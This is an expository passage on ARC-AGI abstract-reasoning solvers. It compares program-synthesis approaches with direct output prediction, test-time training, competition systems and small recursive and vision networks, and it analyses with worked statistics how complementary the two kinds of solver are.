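The program writer of Li and colleagues describes the rule in English before writing Python. *Hypothesis Search* (Wang, Zelikman and colleagues, 2023) had tested what each language contributes, using GPT-4 without further training on 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks and allowing one answer per task. GPT-4 first wrote 64 possible descriptions of the rule and condensed them into eight. It then wrote eight programs for each description and revised those that failed on the demonstration pairs up to three times. This solved 30% of the tasks, compared with 17% when GPT-4 predicted the grid directly and 23% when it wrote 64 programs without describing the rule first.

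The table shows how much of the improvement depends on revision and on who wrote the description.

| Description given to the program writer | Solved without revision | Solved after three rounds of revision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | not reported |
| GPT-4's own, condensed to eight | 24% | 30% |
| GPT-4's own, a correct one chosen by a person | 26% | 33% |
| Written by a person, from LARC | 38% | 45% |

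Before revision, GPT-4's condensed descriptions raised the score by only one percentage point over using no description. Most of the gain from 23% to 30% may therefore come from revision, which the programs written without a description did not get. Human descriptions alone raised the score by 15 points. GPT-4 could use a good description, but it often failed to produce one. A human judge found a correct rule among its 64 attempts for only 49 of the 100 tasks, and GPT-4 turned 33 of those into working programs.

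Describing the rule first helped more clearly on a simpler benchmark, where the solver has to find a rule that turns one list of numbers into another. Wang and colleagues' solver scored 69% with 64 programs, each written from a different description, and 59% with 64 programs written without descriptions. On spreadsheet problems, both methods scored 94.3%. The descriptions probably help by making the programs more varied, which matters little when the model can already write the right one.

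Given human-written descriptions of the rules, GPT-4 scored 45% when it turned them into Python programs but only 19% when it had to draw the output grid itself. It also scored 19% when it drew the grid from its own descriptions. In 2023, then, a strong model could read a correct rule and still fail to carry it out. *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (2023) reports a similar pattern on other rule-learning benchmarks, where language models were excellent at proposing rules in words and achieved strong results once a symbolic interpreter had filtered the proposals.

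Translating English into Python causes errors of its own. One person's LARC description refers to a "color pattern on the left side", which GPT-4 took to mean the first three columns. GPT-4 wrote a correct program from its own description of the same task, which mentions a 3x3 coloured square. Another task requires filling an irregular shape in an irregular way, and GPT-4 failed to code it even with a correct description. Wang and colleagues remark that people would also find it hard to program. A person can describe the step as "fill it in", but a program needs an exact test for which cells are inside the shape.

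Rules like that led Berman to replace Python with English in his second system. He told the newsletter Roko's Basilisk that by 2025 the models had become strong enough to verify English descriptions. In his system, Grok-4 writes 30 sets of instructions for a task. If none is perfect, it writes up to ten more that revise or combine the best ones. Trelis claims that this approach was not possible with models weaker than Grok-4, and GPT-4's 19% is consistent with that claim.

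Without exact execution, the check on the demonstration pairs becomes unreliable. If a model carries out a correct instruction without a mistake on 90% of grids, it will reproduce all three demonstration outputs only 73% of the time, so the correct instruction will fail the check in more than a quarter of cases. A correct program such as `max(x)` passes every time. Berman gives partial credit for correct cells, which should keep many of these instructions from being discarded. He also reports that models confidently call an object symmetrical when it plainly isn't, and cannot see the error when corrected. In his system the same model writes the rule and applies it, so this kind of error can affect both steps. A Python function that compares the two halves cell by cell would not make it.

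A capable reader can also make a bad instruction look good. "Give back the big one" is too vague to run as code, but a model may guess what it means and produce the correct output. In LARC, the builders saw no demonstration pairs, so a correct drawing was fairly good evidence that the description conveyed the rule. A high score is weaker evidence when the model has other clues to the rule.

Berman's system and Pang's library of Python programs offer the closest available comparison between the two languages, since both used Grok-4. Berman's system, which writes its instructions in English, scored 2.5 percentage points higher on ARC-AGI-1 and 3.4 higher on ARC-AGI-2, but on ARC-AGI-1 it cost more than three times as much per task. Part of the cost comes from checking, because scoring 40 sets of instructions on three demonstration pairs takes 120 model calls, while running 40 short Python functions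 costs almost nothing. The systems also differ in how they search and in what they carry over from earlier tasks, so a lead of two or three points doesn't establish which language is better.

Many systems use both natural-language descriptions and programs. Imbue, whose search evolves Python programs, asks the model to explain the rule in natural language before writing code. The program can still be checked exactly, and the model can settle on an idea before working out loops and indices. This approach does not help with rules that nobody can code neatly.

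### Imitating the reasoning or only its result

The instructions that people give each other show only part of their thinking, though Acquaviva and colleagues treat them as evidence of it. People write a description after finding the rule, for a reader who needs to apply it, and they leave out the guesses that failed. The description "give back the biggest" does not record whether its author first considered the middle number, or what ruled that out. Seeds leave out the same things. One of Li and colleagues' seeds even includes a numbered plan for carrying out the rule, which is to find the pattern's symmetries and then use them to restore the hidden cells. The plan doesn't explain how someone looking at the grids would realise that the rule depended on symmetry.

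The generated problems contain even less human reasoning, because the pipeline generates a rule first and then computes pairs that obey it. Neither a person nor a model has ever inferred the rule from those pairs. The program writer has to learn to do so, and the method it learns through gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of its weights) may not resemble a person's.

The seeds can pass on a sense of which rules are likely. A model trained on descriptions full of objects, holes, symmetry and falling will try "the largest object" long before "the object with an odd number of cells", as most people would. Human reasoning also relies on this sense, since the demonstration pairs alone never single out one rule. But the models resemble people only to a limited extent, even in this respect. Li and colleagues found that their models did better than people on the fifth of tasks people find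 hardest and worse on the fifth they find easiest. They conclude that some rules are simple in code but hard for people to see, and that people have prior knowledge that the generated programs do not cover.

The comments that the program writer learns to produce may not describe its own program correctly. In one example from Li and colleagues, the comment describes repeating a diagonal pattern until it fills the grid, but the code replaces each grey cell with a small blue and red checkerboard, which is what matches the demonstration pairs. The filter runs the program without checking the comment, so a solver can score well even when its explanations are wrong.

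Training on complete records of people solving puzzles, including their false starts, would come closer to imitating their reasoning. LARC records every step the builders took while drawing, but they were following instructions, not looking for a rule. More recent models learn to search by reinforcement learning instead. Berman describes how rewarding a model for correct final answers teaches it to produce chains of reasoning that lead to them. Such a model practises finding rules, including backing out of wrong guesses, but it isn't rewarded for reaching the answer the way a person would.

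## The case for predicting the output directly

A solver that writes a program has to choose a rule before it can answer. Supporters of direct solvers question whether that step is necessary. Their argument goes back to Vladimir Vapnik, who advised against solving a more general problem as a step towards solving a specific one. A rule is more general than an answer because it fixes an output for every input, while the task asks for only one. For example, "take the largest" and "take the middle element" both give 8 on the test input (3, 8, 5), so a solver that only needs the answer doesn't have to choose between them.

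The advice works less well when the output is large. Predicting 900 cells correctly requires capturing most of the rule in some form, so a direct solver for ARC cannot avoid the general problem altogether. But it does not have to express the rule in code, which helps with steps that are hard to program, such as filling an irregular shape.

### Averaging over rules

Suppose a solver has seen the two demonstration pairs of the three-number problem and considers three rules possible. The test input is (3, 2, 7).

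| Rule | Probability | Output for (3, 2, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the middle element | 0.40 | 2 |
| Take the largest | 0.35 | 7 |
| Take the largest odd number | 0.25 | 7 |

A solver that commits to the single most probable rule answers 2 and is right with probability 0.40. A solver that adds up the probabilities of all the rules behind each output answers 7 and is right with probability 0.60. Statisticians call this Bayesian model averaging. In general,

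p(y | pairs, x_test) = sum over rules f of p(f | pairs) × [f(x_test) = y]

where the bracket equals 1 if rule f gives the output y and 0 if it does not.

Training moves a direct solver towards this sum. Li and colleagues penalise their direct network by the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the correct output. If 7 is correct in 60% of the training problems that look like this one, the average penalty is lowest when the network gives 7 a probability of 0.60. A perfectly trained network would therefore average over the rules without listing them. Real networks only approximate this, and their probabilities reflect the mix of puzzles in the training data, which may differ from the mix in the test.

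Voting over programs approximates the same sum. If 100 sampled programs pass the filter in the proportions given in the table, 60 of them output 7. The Bayesian argument therefore counts only against trusting a single program. The direct solver still has an advantage, because its average can include rules that a program writer would rarely produce or could not write down.

Averaging can produce an unlikely grid if a network does it separately for each cell. Suppose an output has two cells, and one rule gives red then blue (probability 0.40), another gives blue then red (0.35), and a third gives red twice (0.25). Red has a probability of 0.65 in the first cell and 0.60 in the second, so the network outputs red twice, the least probable of the three grids. A network that generates cells in order avoids this mistake because its prediction for the second cell depends on the color it chose for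 the first.

### Training on the task itself

Language models with frozen weights were poor direct solvers. In *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025), Cole and Osman cite an experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that put the whole task in the prompt and solved 6.75% of the public test set. They conclude that frozen models recognise some patterns but struggle with the abstraction that ARC requires. Their remedy was test-time training, which they first used on ARC in 2023.

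After the 2024 competition, Chollet and colleagues wrote that no direct solver without test-time training scored above 11%. This is a little too strong, since Li and colleagues report 18% on the private tasks for a version without it. Still, the best solvers that used test-time training scored above 50%.

Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) describe the procedure in detail in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*. They start by turning the task's demonstration pairs into practice tasks. They hide the output of each pair in turn and keep the other pairs as demonstrations, so three pairs give three practice tasks with known answers. The three-number problem has two pairs, so it gives two practice tasks. In one, the network is given (1, 9, 3) with its output, 9, and has to predict the output for (2, 7, 4).

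The researchers then create more practice tasks by transforming the existing ones. A square grid has eight symmetries: four rotations (counting no rotation), each with or without a reflection. Applying each symmetry to every grid in a task gives eight versions of that task, so 3 tasks become 24. Swapping colours throughout a task, such as red for blue, produces many more. Ten colour schemes would give 240 tasks, close to the researchers' limit of 250. They also shuffle the order of the demonstrations.

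A transformed task may have a different rule from the original. If objects fall to the bottom of the grid, then after a quarter turn clockwise they move to the left. This doesn't harm training, because the rotated pairs still share one rule and the network is trained to infer a rule from pairs.

Next, the researchers train an adapter, a small set of added parameters, on these tasks. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the network's own weights alone and adds a correction to each large table of weights. The correction needs few parameters because it is the product of two thin tables. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million, a correction of rank 64 has 2 × 4,096 × 64 = 524,288 parameters, about 3% as many. The network learns to predict the hidden output, and also the output of each demonstration after the first from the ones before it. The researchers train a new adapter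 for every task.

Finally, the network predicts the real test output under several transformations. If the researchers rotate the task by 90 degrees, for example, they rotate the predicted grid back before comparing it with the others. The three most common grids within each transformation enter a second round of voting, where the two most common become the two attempts. The researchers prefer this to drawing random samples from a single version of the task because they have no direct way to make those samples differ while keeping each grid coherent.

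### How much each part contributes

Akyürek and colleagues tested the parts of test-time training on 80 public validation tasks with a network of one billion parameters. The network solved 5% of the tasks without test-time training and 29% with the full procedure. Leaving out the symmetries and colour swaps reduced the number of solved tasks the most, by 55%. Training on each pair separately, instead of on practice tasks with demonstrations, reduced it by 38%, and training one adapter for all tasks together reduced it by 24%. Ignoring the outputs of the demonstrations lowered the score only from 29% to 26%, a difference of about two tasks that could be chance. The 29% may be slightly too high, because the researchers tuned the training settings on the same 80 tasks.

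The 38% loss suggests that the network benefits from practice at using demonstrations. Training on separate pairs teaches it to map these particular inputs to their outputs. The practice tasks instead resemble the final task, where it receives all the demonstration pairs together with a new input.

The procedure raised an 8-billion-parameter network's score across the 400 public validation tasks from 18.3% to 47.1%. The direct network that Li and colleagues had trained scored 53.0% with the same procedure.

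Li and colleagues' own, simpler version of test-time training scored lower on the same tasks. The table shows the effects of this version and of reranking, which scores each candidate grid by the probability the network assigns it under several transformations of the task.

| | Without test-time training | With test-time training |
|---|---|---|
| Without reranking | 29.125% | 39.25% |
| With reranking | 35.25% | 43.00% |

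The two additions add 10.125 and 6.125 points separately but 13.875 together, which is less than their sum, so they must partly correct the same failures. These results are from 2024, with networks that are small by current standards.

Test-time training also helped outside ARC. BIG-Bench Hard contains 27 mostly verbal problem types, such as matching brackets and ordering adjectives. Akyürek and colleagues gave an 8-billion-parameter language model ten worked examples of each type. The model averaged 50.5% with the examples only in the prompt and 57.8% when it was also trained on them. Rotations and colour swaps don't apply to these problems, so the gain came from practice tasks and shuffling alone.

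The gain was uneven across the 27 problem types, with twelve improving by at least two points and two falling by at least two. Accuracy fell from 85.7% to 80.4% on evaluating logical expressions, which needs explicit step-by-step computation. The researchers suspect that test-time training suits problems with a regular structure that the model has not seen before, but they leave the question open. A single adapter for all the problem types worked better than separate ones, the opposite of the result on ARC. They attribute this to the instructions, which identify the problem type in plain text, whereas all ARC tasks look alike.

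### The competition solvers

A team called the ARChitects won the 2024 ARC competition with 53.5% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1. Another team, MindsAI, scored 55.5% with test-time training but was ineligible for a prize because it did not publish its code. The ARChitects started from an 8-billion-parameter language model, trained it on transformed copies of each task, and changed how it generates and chooses grids. Their generator builds grids cell by cell and abandons any partial grid whose probability falls below a threshold, so it finds every complete grid above the threshold, which random sampling cannot guarantee.

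The ARChitects choose among the grids by multiplying the probabilities that the network gives each one under different transformations, so a grid with a very low probability under any of them is unlikely to be chosen. Suppose grid A has probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.01 in three versions of the task, and grid B has 0.3 in each. A vote would choose A, which has the higher probability in two of the three versions. The ARChitects' method would choose B, because its product is 0.027 and A's is 0.0025.

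NVARC, the winner of the 2025 competition, built on this design. ARC Prize describes the entry as an ensemble of a solver in the ARChitects' style and components based on a much smaller recursive network. It scored 24.03% at a cost of $0.20 per task, about a twentieth of what Pang's program search cost for a similar score on a different set of tasks. The ARChitects came second with 16.53%, using a new model that fills in and revises the whole grid instead of writing it from start to finish.

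Nguyen and Trinh describe how NVARC's main model, which has 4 billion parameters, handles a task:

1. It trains a new adapter on 128 transformed copies of the demonstrations (eight symmetries times 16 colour schemes).
2. It shows the model each test input in 16 versions.
3. In each version, it keeps every output whose probability stays above 0.2. Probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so at most four outputs survive per version.
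4. It undoes the transformations and scores each distinct grid under eight new ones.
5. It submits the two grids with the best combination of how often the search found them and how probable they look in the new versions.

The process takes about 9 to 23 minutes per task on one mid-range data-centre graphics processor (GPU). In repeated runs, Nguyen and Trinh measured an average of 28.96% on the semi-private tasks, which ARC Prize keeps unpublished but uses to test commercial models. Further training on 1,920 records of real ARC tasks raised this to 31.72%, and better use of the available processors raised it to 33.06%. None of the versions trained on Nguyen and Trinh's own synthetic puzzles improved on the one trained on real tasks, although about 90% of the puzzles in NVARC's original training were synthetic. More synthetic data evidently isn't enough if the puzzles differ too much from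 the real ones. For example, their synthetic puzzles mostly have outputs smaller than the inputs, while in 70% of the pairs in the public evaluation tasks the output has the same shape as the input.

### Networks with a few million parameters

The competition solvers start from language models with billions of parameters. Far smaller networks, not trained on language, have since achieved surprisingly good scores. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2025) treats a task as converting one image into another. Its solver, Vision ARC (VARC), enlarges a grid by a random factor and places it at a random position on a canvas of 64 by 64 cells, so that the network learns to ignore absolute size and position. This and other computer vision techniques raised the score by 27.7 points over a plain version of the same network.

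VARC's network takes one grid and a task token as input. The token is a list of learned numbers that identifies the task. For a new task, the token starts out random, and VARC uses the demonstration pairs only to adjust the token and the network's weights during test-time training. This training is therefore VARC's only source of information about the rule, whereas Li and colleagues' network also receives the pairs in its prompt.

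The network predicts each cell separately, so it could mix the outputs of different rules, as in the red and blue example. Small errors also add up. A network that got each of 100 cells right 99% of the time, independently, would get the whole grid right only 37% of the time. Hu and colleagues made predictions from 510 differently placed and transformed versions of the test input, then took a vote among the whole grids. This raised the score from 35.9% to 49.8% with one attempt, and allowing a second attempt raised it to 54.5%.

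The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) is smaller still, with 7 million parameters. In each of up to 16 rounds, it uses the question and its current answer to update a separate working state several times, then uses that state to revise the answer. The TRM paper won the first paper prize in 2025, according to Chollet and colleagues. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that the model achieves most of its performance in the first round, even though the repeated revision resembles step-by-step reasoning. It also found that TRM depends completely on an embedding that identifies the puzzle, and that voting over transformed versions of the puzzle adds substantially to its score. TRM therefore seems to owe much of its success to techniques it shares with other direct solvers.

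CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, goes furthest in doing without prior training. For each puzzle, it trains a randomly initialised network of 76,000 parameters on that puzzle alone. Training minimises the number of bits needed to describe the puzzle, counting both the bits that specify the network and those that correct its errors. Capturing the puzzle's rule should shorten the description, because the network then doesn't have to store the outputs cell by cell. Program searches that prefer the shortest program follow the same principle, but CompressARC adjusts weights gradually instead of searching through code.

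| Solver | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Time or cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARChitects, 2024 | 8 billion | 53.5% | not reported | at most about 7 minutes on one GPU |
| NVARC | 4 billion | not reported | 24.03% | $0.20 |
| VARC | 18 million | 54.5% | 8.3% | about 70 seconds on one GPU |
| VARC, several networks | 73 million | 60.4% | 11.1% | not reported |
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% | not reported |
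| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20% | 4% | about 20 minutes on one consumer GPU |

The ARChitects and NVARC scores come from private competition tasks, and the time for the ARChitects is calculated from the competition's limit of 12 hours for 100 tasks. The small networks mostly ran on public tasks, so the rows are not strictly comparable. All the small networks score much lower on ARC-AGI-2. Making them bigger doesn't necessarily help, since a VARC network with 66 million parameters scored 53.0%, slightly below the one with 18 million.

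### How much training, and when

The small networks also differ in how much training they get. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026), in *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, point out that under their usual settings, TRM gets about 20 times as much test-time training per task as VARC. TRM normally also trains on the demonstration pairs of all the test tasks at once, before answering any of them. VARC handles each test task separately but trains beforehand on hundreds of thousands of generated examples. Any of these choices could account for a difference in their published scores.

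In their study, published in October 2026, they removed the generated examples, made both solvers handle test tasks one at a time, and varied the amount of training. They measure it by the number of training pairs the network encounters:

B = D × V × P

B is the product of D, V and P, where D is the number of demonstration pairs, V is the number of versions of the task (the original and its transformed copies), and P is the number of times the network sees each version. With three pairs and 100 presentations of each version, B is 15,300 for 51 versions and 300,300 for 1,001. Combining two values of B and two of V at test time with five amounts of earlier training gave 20 settings for each solver.

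Increasing B from 15,300 to 300,300 improved the score in every comparison, with a median gain of 6.13 points for VARC and 5.38 for TRM. But VARC's time per task rose from about two or three minutes to nearly half an hour on a powerful GPU. Using more versions with the same B helped TRM in nine of ten comparisons but VARC in only three of ten. For a given B, VARC often seems to gain more from repeating a few versions than from adding new ones.

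VARC relied less on earlier training than TRM did. Its best score was 35.50% without any and 40.00% after training on the public ARC tasks, while TRM's best score was 19.63% without earlier training and 37.50% with it. Tripling the amount of earlier training improved VARC in only half of the comparisons. Each result comes from a single run, so differences of a point or two mean little. The paper does not rank the two designs, because VARC has more than twice as many parameters. Still, the 2.5-point gap between their best scores is much smaller than the gap of about 10 points between their published scores.

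### Checking an answer without a program

Critics object that a direct solver cannot filter its answers as program solvers do. VARC's network can run on the demonstration inputs, but it has just trained on those pairs, and its 18 million parameters are more than enough to memorise three grids. Failing to reproduce the demonstration outputs would be a warning sign, but success would be little evidence that the network had learned the rule, as with a program that merely lists those outputs.

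Agreement across transformed versions of a task is a partial check on a predicted answer. If a network has inferred the rule, rotating the task should rotate its answer and change nothing else. A chance error in one version will probably not recur in the others. Voting and reranking both rely on this agreement. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes another solver that combines the likelihood of each candidate answer across transformed versions of the task.

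The check can't catch a mistake that the network makes in every version. One symmetry of the three-number problem is reversing the triples, which turns (8, 2, 5) into (5, 2, 8). "Take the middle element" gives 2 both times, so a network that had learned this unintended rule would pass the check. The transformations also have to suit the problem. Swapping digits the way ARC solvers swap colours would break "take the largest", since 8 might become 1, but not "take the middle element", so the check would favour the wrong rule. The swaps are fairly safe in ARC because its colours have no order, but many other problems have no equivalent transformation.

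Results differ on how well agreement picks out the right answer. In Akyürek and colleagues' tests, the two-round vote scored close to an ideal judge that always chooses the correct grid when it is among the candidates. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck found a larger gap. In one setting, VARC generated the correct grid for 52.62% of tasks but submitted it for only 39.25%, and TRM generated it for 50.38% but submitted it for 33.37%. Agreement therefore missed about a quarter of the correct answers VARC generated and a third of those TRM generated. The number of candidates may explain part of the difference between the studies, since VARC made about 10,000 predictions per test input in that setting, and a longer list is more likely to contain the correct grid. McGovern reports a similar gap in *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025). With 1,000 guesses, TRM often solved more than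 20% of tasks as hard as those in ARC-AGI-2, well above its score with two.

A direct solver can also test itself on demonstration pairs that it has not trained on. The practice tasks of Akyürek and colleagues cannot serve as this test, because each pair is the hidden one in some task and the adapter trains on all the tasks. A fair test needs a separate adapter for each hidden pair, trained without that pair. With three pairs, the solver would train three adapters for testing and a fourth for the real answer, using roughly four times the compute. The test would also evaluate the training procedure more than the answer itself, since the fourth adapter has different weights from the three tested. Over many tasks, held-out accuracy could still indicate which answers deserve more trust, and a solver could use it to decide when to spend more time on a task.

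Nguyen and Trinh add a check to direct prediction. They use a larger language model that reasons at length and predicts the grid, then writes a Python program for the same task and runs it on the demonstration pairs. If the program reproduces the demonstration outputs, its output for the test input can serve as the second attempt. A version of this system scored 44.03% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, under the same hardware and time limits as their best NVARC run. They attribute the gain to several changes in how they run the model and do not isolate the program's effect.

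## Which tasks each kind of solver gets right, and why

Two solvers with the same score may have solved entirely different tasks. The main evidence that program solvers and direct solvers succeed on different tasks comes from an experiment by Li and colleagues, who compared the two while keeping almost everything else the same.

### One language model trained in two ways

The researchers trained two copies of Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on the same 100,000 generated problems. One learned to write a Python program for each problem, and the other to write the output grid. On the 400 public validation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, with two attempts per task, the program solver scored 11.07%, the direct solver 13.50%, and an ensemble of the two 19.50%.

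These scores correspond to about 44 tasks for the program solver, 54 for the direct solver and 78 for the ensemble. Because the ensemble solved about 24 more tasks than the direct solver, the program solver must have solved at least that many that the direct solver missed. Similarly, the direct solver must have solved at least 34 or so that the program solver missed, which leaves at most about 20 that both solved. This agrees with Li and colleagues' summary that each solver failed on most of the tasks the other solved.

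Training involves chance, so even two program solvers trained in the same way would differ somewhat. To test whether chance could explain the result, the researchers trained many copies of each solver with different random seeds and measured the correlation between the sets of tasks that different copies solved. The correlation was strong between two solvers of the same kind, but not between a program solver and a direct solver. In the conference version of the paper, Li and colleagues report p < .004 for this difference, meaning that a difference this large would appear less than 0.4% of the time if the kind of solver had no effect on the correlations.

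The two solvers differed in more than whether they wrote a program or a grid. The researchers trained only a small set of added parameters for the program solver but retrained all the weights of the direct solver. The program solver drew up to 2,048 samples per task, while the direct solver ran a single beam search. The researchers also chose Llama because it had already learned from source code, which may have helped the program solver. The experiment therefore shows that these two set-ups succeed on different tasks. The difference in output is the most obvious cause, but the evidence for that would be stronger if both solvers had been trained the same way.

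### Counting squares and judging shapes

One ARC task that suits a program solver shows coloured squares scattered over a grid. The output contains a bar for each colour, as tall as the number of squares of that colour. Li and colleagues print a program, generated by their solver, that counts the squares in one loop and draws the bars in another. If there are seven red squares, the second loop colours seven cells red. A direct solver has to work out the number inside its network and then produce a bar of exactly seven red cells, since six or eight would fail the task.

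A direct solver is better suited to judging whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical. Suppose a task's output keeps only the horizontal shapes. If every shape is a solid bar, a program can compare width with height in one line. But if one shape is a bar six cells wide and two high, with a thin tail of five cells hanging from one end, it is taller than it is wide, although most people would probably still call it horizontal. The program writer would need a different measure, such as one that gives the thick part more weight, and several measures might fit the demonstration pairs. A direct solver can combine many such cues without stating any of them.

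Li and colleagues found this division on ConceptARC, where they allowed three attempts per test input. The program solver did relatively well on concepts such as counting, and the direct solver on judging whether a shape was more horizontal or vertical, or nearer the top or bottom. The direct solver also did well on ConceptARC as a whole. The researchers suggest this is because each task isolates one concept, so being able to chain several operations exactly helps less.

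Some of the program solver's mistakes suggest how it goes wrong on visual rules. For one ARC task, it correctly wrote a program that turns red objects pink if they have more than three cells. For another, it wrote a program that turns single-coloured five-by-five squares yellow. It also wrote one that colours a shape yellow if the grid has up to ten purple cells, green if it has 11 to 20, and so on. The last two programs reproduce every demonstration pair but fail on the test input, presumably because their numbers fitted the examples by accident. A program writer can always express a visual difference as a size or a count, and with only three examples to separate, some number will often work.

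Newer results on direct prediction partly agree with this pattern. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 100 new tasks for each of ConceptARC's 16 concepts and tested models that output grids. The table gives the accuracy of two language models that reason before answering and of VARC, the small vision network described earlier, which the researchers trained on tasks they generated.

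| Concept | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemma 4 31B | VARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 83.27% | 80.03% | 16.73% |
| Above and below | 73.40% | 75.30% | 37.07% |
| Horizontal and vertical | 73.17% | 64.23% | 9.33% |
| Order | 40.27% | 28.30% | 0.10% |
| Same and different | 36.27% | 44.10% | 12.60% |
| Count | 33.30% | 27.53% | 5.27% |
| Average of all 16 concepts | 63.48% | 58.00% | 17.59% |

All three models are weak at counting and strong at judging whether one thing is above or below another. However, VARC scores well below its own average on horizontal and vertical shapes, which should suit a direct solver. The study includes no program solver, so counting tasks may be harder for both kinds of solver. Only a comparison of both kinds on the same tasks can show that counting favours programs, and the evidence for that still comes from the 2024 experiment.

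### Tasks that people find hard

How difficult a task is for people does not explain which kind of solver gets it right. Li and colleagues sorted the validation tasks into five equal groups by how many people had solved them. In every group, each solver solved some tasks that the other missed, even after the direct solver had gone through test-time training.

The models beat people on the hardest fifth of the tasks and trailed them on the easiest fifth. This is partly because the researchers sorted the tasks by human scores. That guarantees that people score lowest in the hardest group and highest in the easiest, while the scores of any solver with different strengths would vary less between groups. Overall, the best ensemble solved 56.75% of the tasks, compared with 60.2% for the average person and 97.8% for the best person.

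### The ensemble rule

The ensemble in these experiments uses the output of a fitting program if there is one, and the direct solver's answer otherwise. The direct solver always gives an answer, so if it came first, the program solver would never be used.

The rule can discard a correct direct prediction when the only programs that fit are false positives. In the three-number problem, suppose the direct solver correctly predicts 8, but every program that passes the filter returns the middle element. The ensemble then answers 2. A solver allowed two attempts could avoid this by submitting one answer from each source.

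The program solver adds little to the ensemble when its search budget is small. On the private competition tasks, it could draw only a few hundred samples and scored 4%. The ensemble scored 19%, one point more than the direct solver alone. On the public validation tasks, with 20,000 samples, the program solver scored 38.00%, the direct solver 43.00% and the ensemble 56.75%.

### How complementary the two solvers are

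The word "complementary" can suggest that each solver succeeds where the other fails. The published scores allow a rough test of this. If the program solver solves a share p of the tasks, the direct solver a share d and the ensemble a share e, then the share o that both solve satisfies

o ≤ p + d − e

The formula gives only an upper limit on the overlap because the ensemble can fail a task that one of its members solved, as in the example with the middle element. For the largest system, the limit is 38.00 + 43.00 − 56.75 = 24.25 percentage points, so the direct solver may also have solved up to 64% of the tasks that the program solver solved. An earlier pair of solvers scored 18.78% and 15.25% separately and 26.50% together, which gives a limit of 7.53 points, or 40% of the tasks its program solver solved.

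The same scores also show the minimum number of tasks each solver adds. In the largest system, the program solver solved at least 55 tasks (13.75% of the total) that the direct solver missed, and the direct solver solved at least 75 (18.75%) that the program solver missed.

For comparison, suppose that the two had succeeded independently, so that solving a task with one made success with the other neither more nor less likely. At least one of them would then have solved

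1 − (1 − 0.38) × (1 − 0.43) = 64.7%

of the tasks. The real ensemble scored eight points less. To reach 64.7% between them, the two solvers would have had to lose about 32 correct direct answers to false-positive programs, which seems like a lot. More likely, they share more successes than independent solvers would. This is hardly surprising, because some ARC tasks are easy for almost any solver and others defeat them all. So the two do not have opposite strengths. They are complementary in the weaker sense that a program solver and a direct solver agree less than two solvers of the same kind.

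The overlap grew as the solvers improved, which could mean that they were becoming more alike. But two solvers that each solve more tasks will share more of them even if they remain just as different. A correlation coefficient takes this into account:

r = (o − pd) / √(p(1 − p) × d(1 − d))

The correlation r is 0 for independent solvers and 1 for solvers that succeed on exactly the same tasks. The values in the table come from applying these formulas to the scores that Li and colleagues published in the two versions of their paper. The overlap is the largest share of the program solver's successes that the direct solver could have matched, and the correlation is r at that overlap.

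| Training problems and direct solver | Program solver | Direct solver | Ensemble | If independent | Overlap, at most | Correlation, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000, descriptions by GPT-4o-mini | 11.07% | 13.50% | 19.50% | 23.1% | 46% | 0.33 |
| 100,000, descriptions by GPT-4 | 18.78% | 15.25% | 26.50% | 31.2% | 40% | 0.33 |
| 200,000, no test-time training | 30.50% | 19.25% | 37.50% | 43.9% | 40% | 0.35 |
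| 400,000, no test-time training | 38.00% | 29.125% | 47.875% | 56.1% | 51% | 0.37 |
| 400,000, test-time training and reranking | 38.00% | 43.00% | 56.75% | 64.7% | 64% | 0.33 |

The largest possible correlation hardly changes, although the last program solver scores more than three times as high as the first. The rise in overlap is therefore about what one would expect from two solvers that improve without becoming more alike. However, the true correlations could have changed while staying below these upper limits.

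Improving the direct solver can reduce the number of tasks that the program solver adds. When Akyürek's team applied their own test-time training to the direct solver and kept the program solver unchanged, the direct solver scored 53.0% and the ensemble 61.9%. The share of tasks that must have come from the program solver alone fell from 13.75% to 8.9%.

### Exact execution

The most common explanation for the split is that a computer runs a program exactly. If a rule has ten steps and a direct solver carries out each one correctly 95% of the time, it will get all ten right only about 60% of the time. A program writer can also get a step wrong, but the resulting program will usually fail on the demonstration pairs and be filtered out, while no similar check catches a direct solver's mistakes on the test input.

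*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea into a general criterion. It distinguishes a computation that has the same structure as the rule behind the data from one that only approximates the rule near its training examples. In one demonstration, a network with twelve hidden units is trained to trace a circle of radius 1 and produces a twelve-cornered polygon whose radius is wrong by up to 0.08. More training examples would help the network place the corners, but the sides would still be straight.

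They argue that in a system with several parts, an output is limited by every approximate part that helps compute it. They write that this predicts the split on ARC between precise compositions and perceptual matching. On this view, the network in a program solver influences which program runs, but only the interpreter turns the test input into the output. In a direct solver, the network computes every cell of the output.

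Rocha and colleagues' criterion explains the direct solver's weakness at precise work better than its strength at visual judgements. An approximate judgement can beat an exact program that implements the wrong rule, but the criterion alone does not show when this will happen. ARC also tolerates more imprecision than a circle does, because each cell has one of ten colours, and a network that gives the right colour a probability of 0.7 still outputs that colour exactly. Rocha and colleagues wrote after the split was known, so the split is a weaker test of their criterion than a new prediction would be.

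Ingram and Merritt (2025), in *A Neural Affinity Framework for Abstract Reasoning*, look for the cause in the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer combines information from different cells as a weighted average, with weights that add up to one. Two identical blue cells weighted 1/2 each have the same average as five weighted 1/5 each, so the average doesn't preserve the number of cells.

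A network can get around this by including one reference cell in the average. With equal weights, the reference cell has a weight of 1/3 beside two blue cells and 1/6 beside five, so the network can work out the count from that weight. But the weights for 20 and 21 blue cells are about 0.048 and 0.045. A difference this small is easy to lose, whereas a program that adds one to a counter doesn't have this problem.

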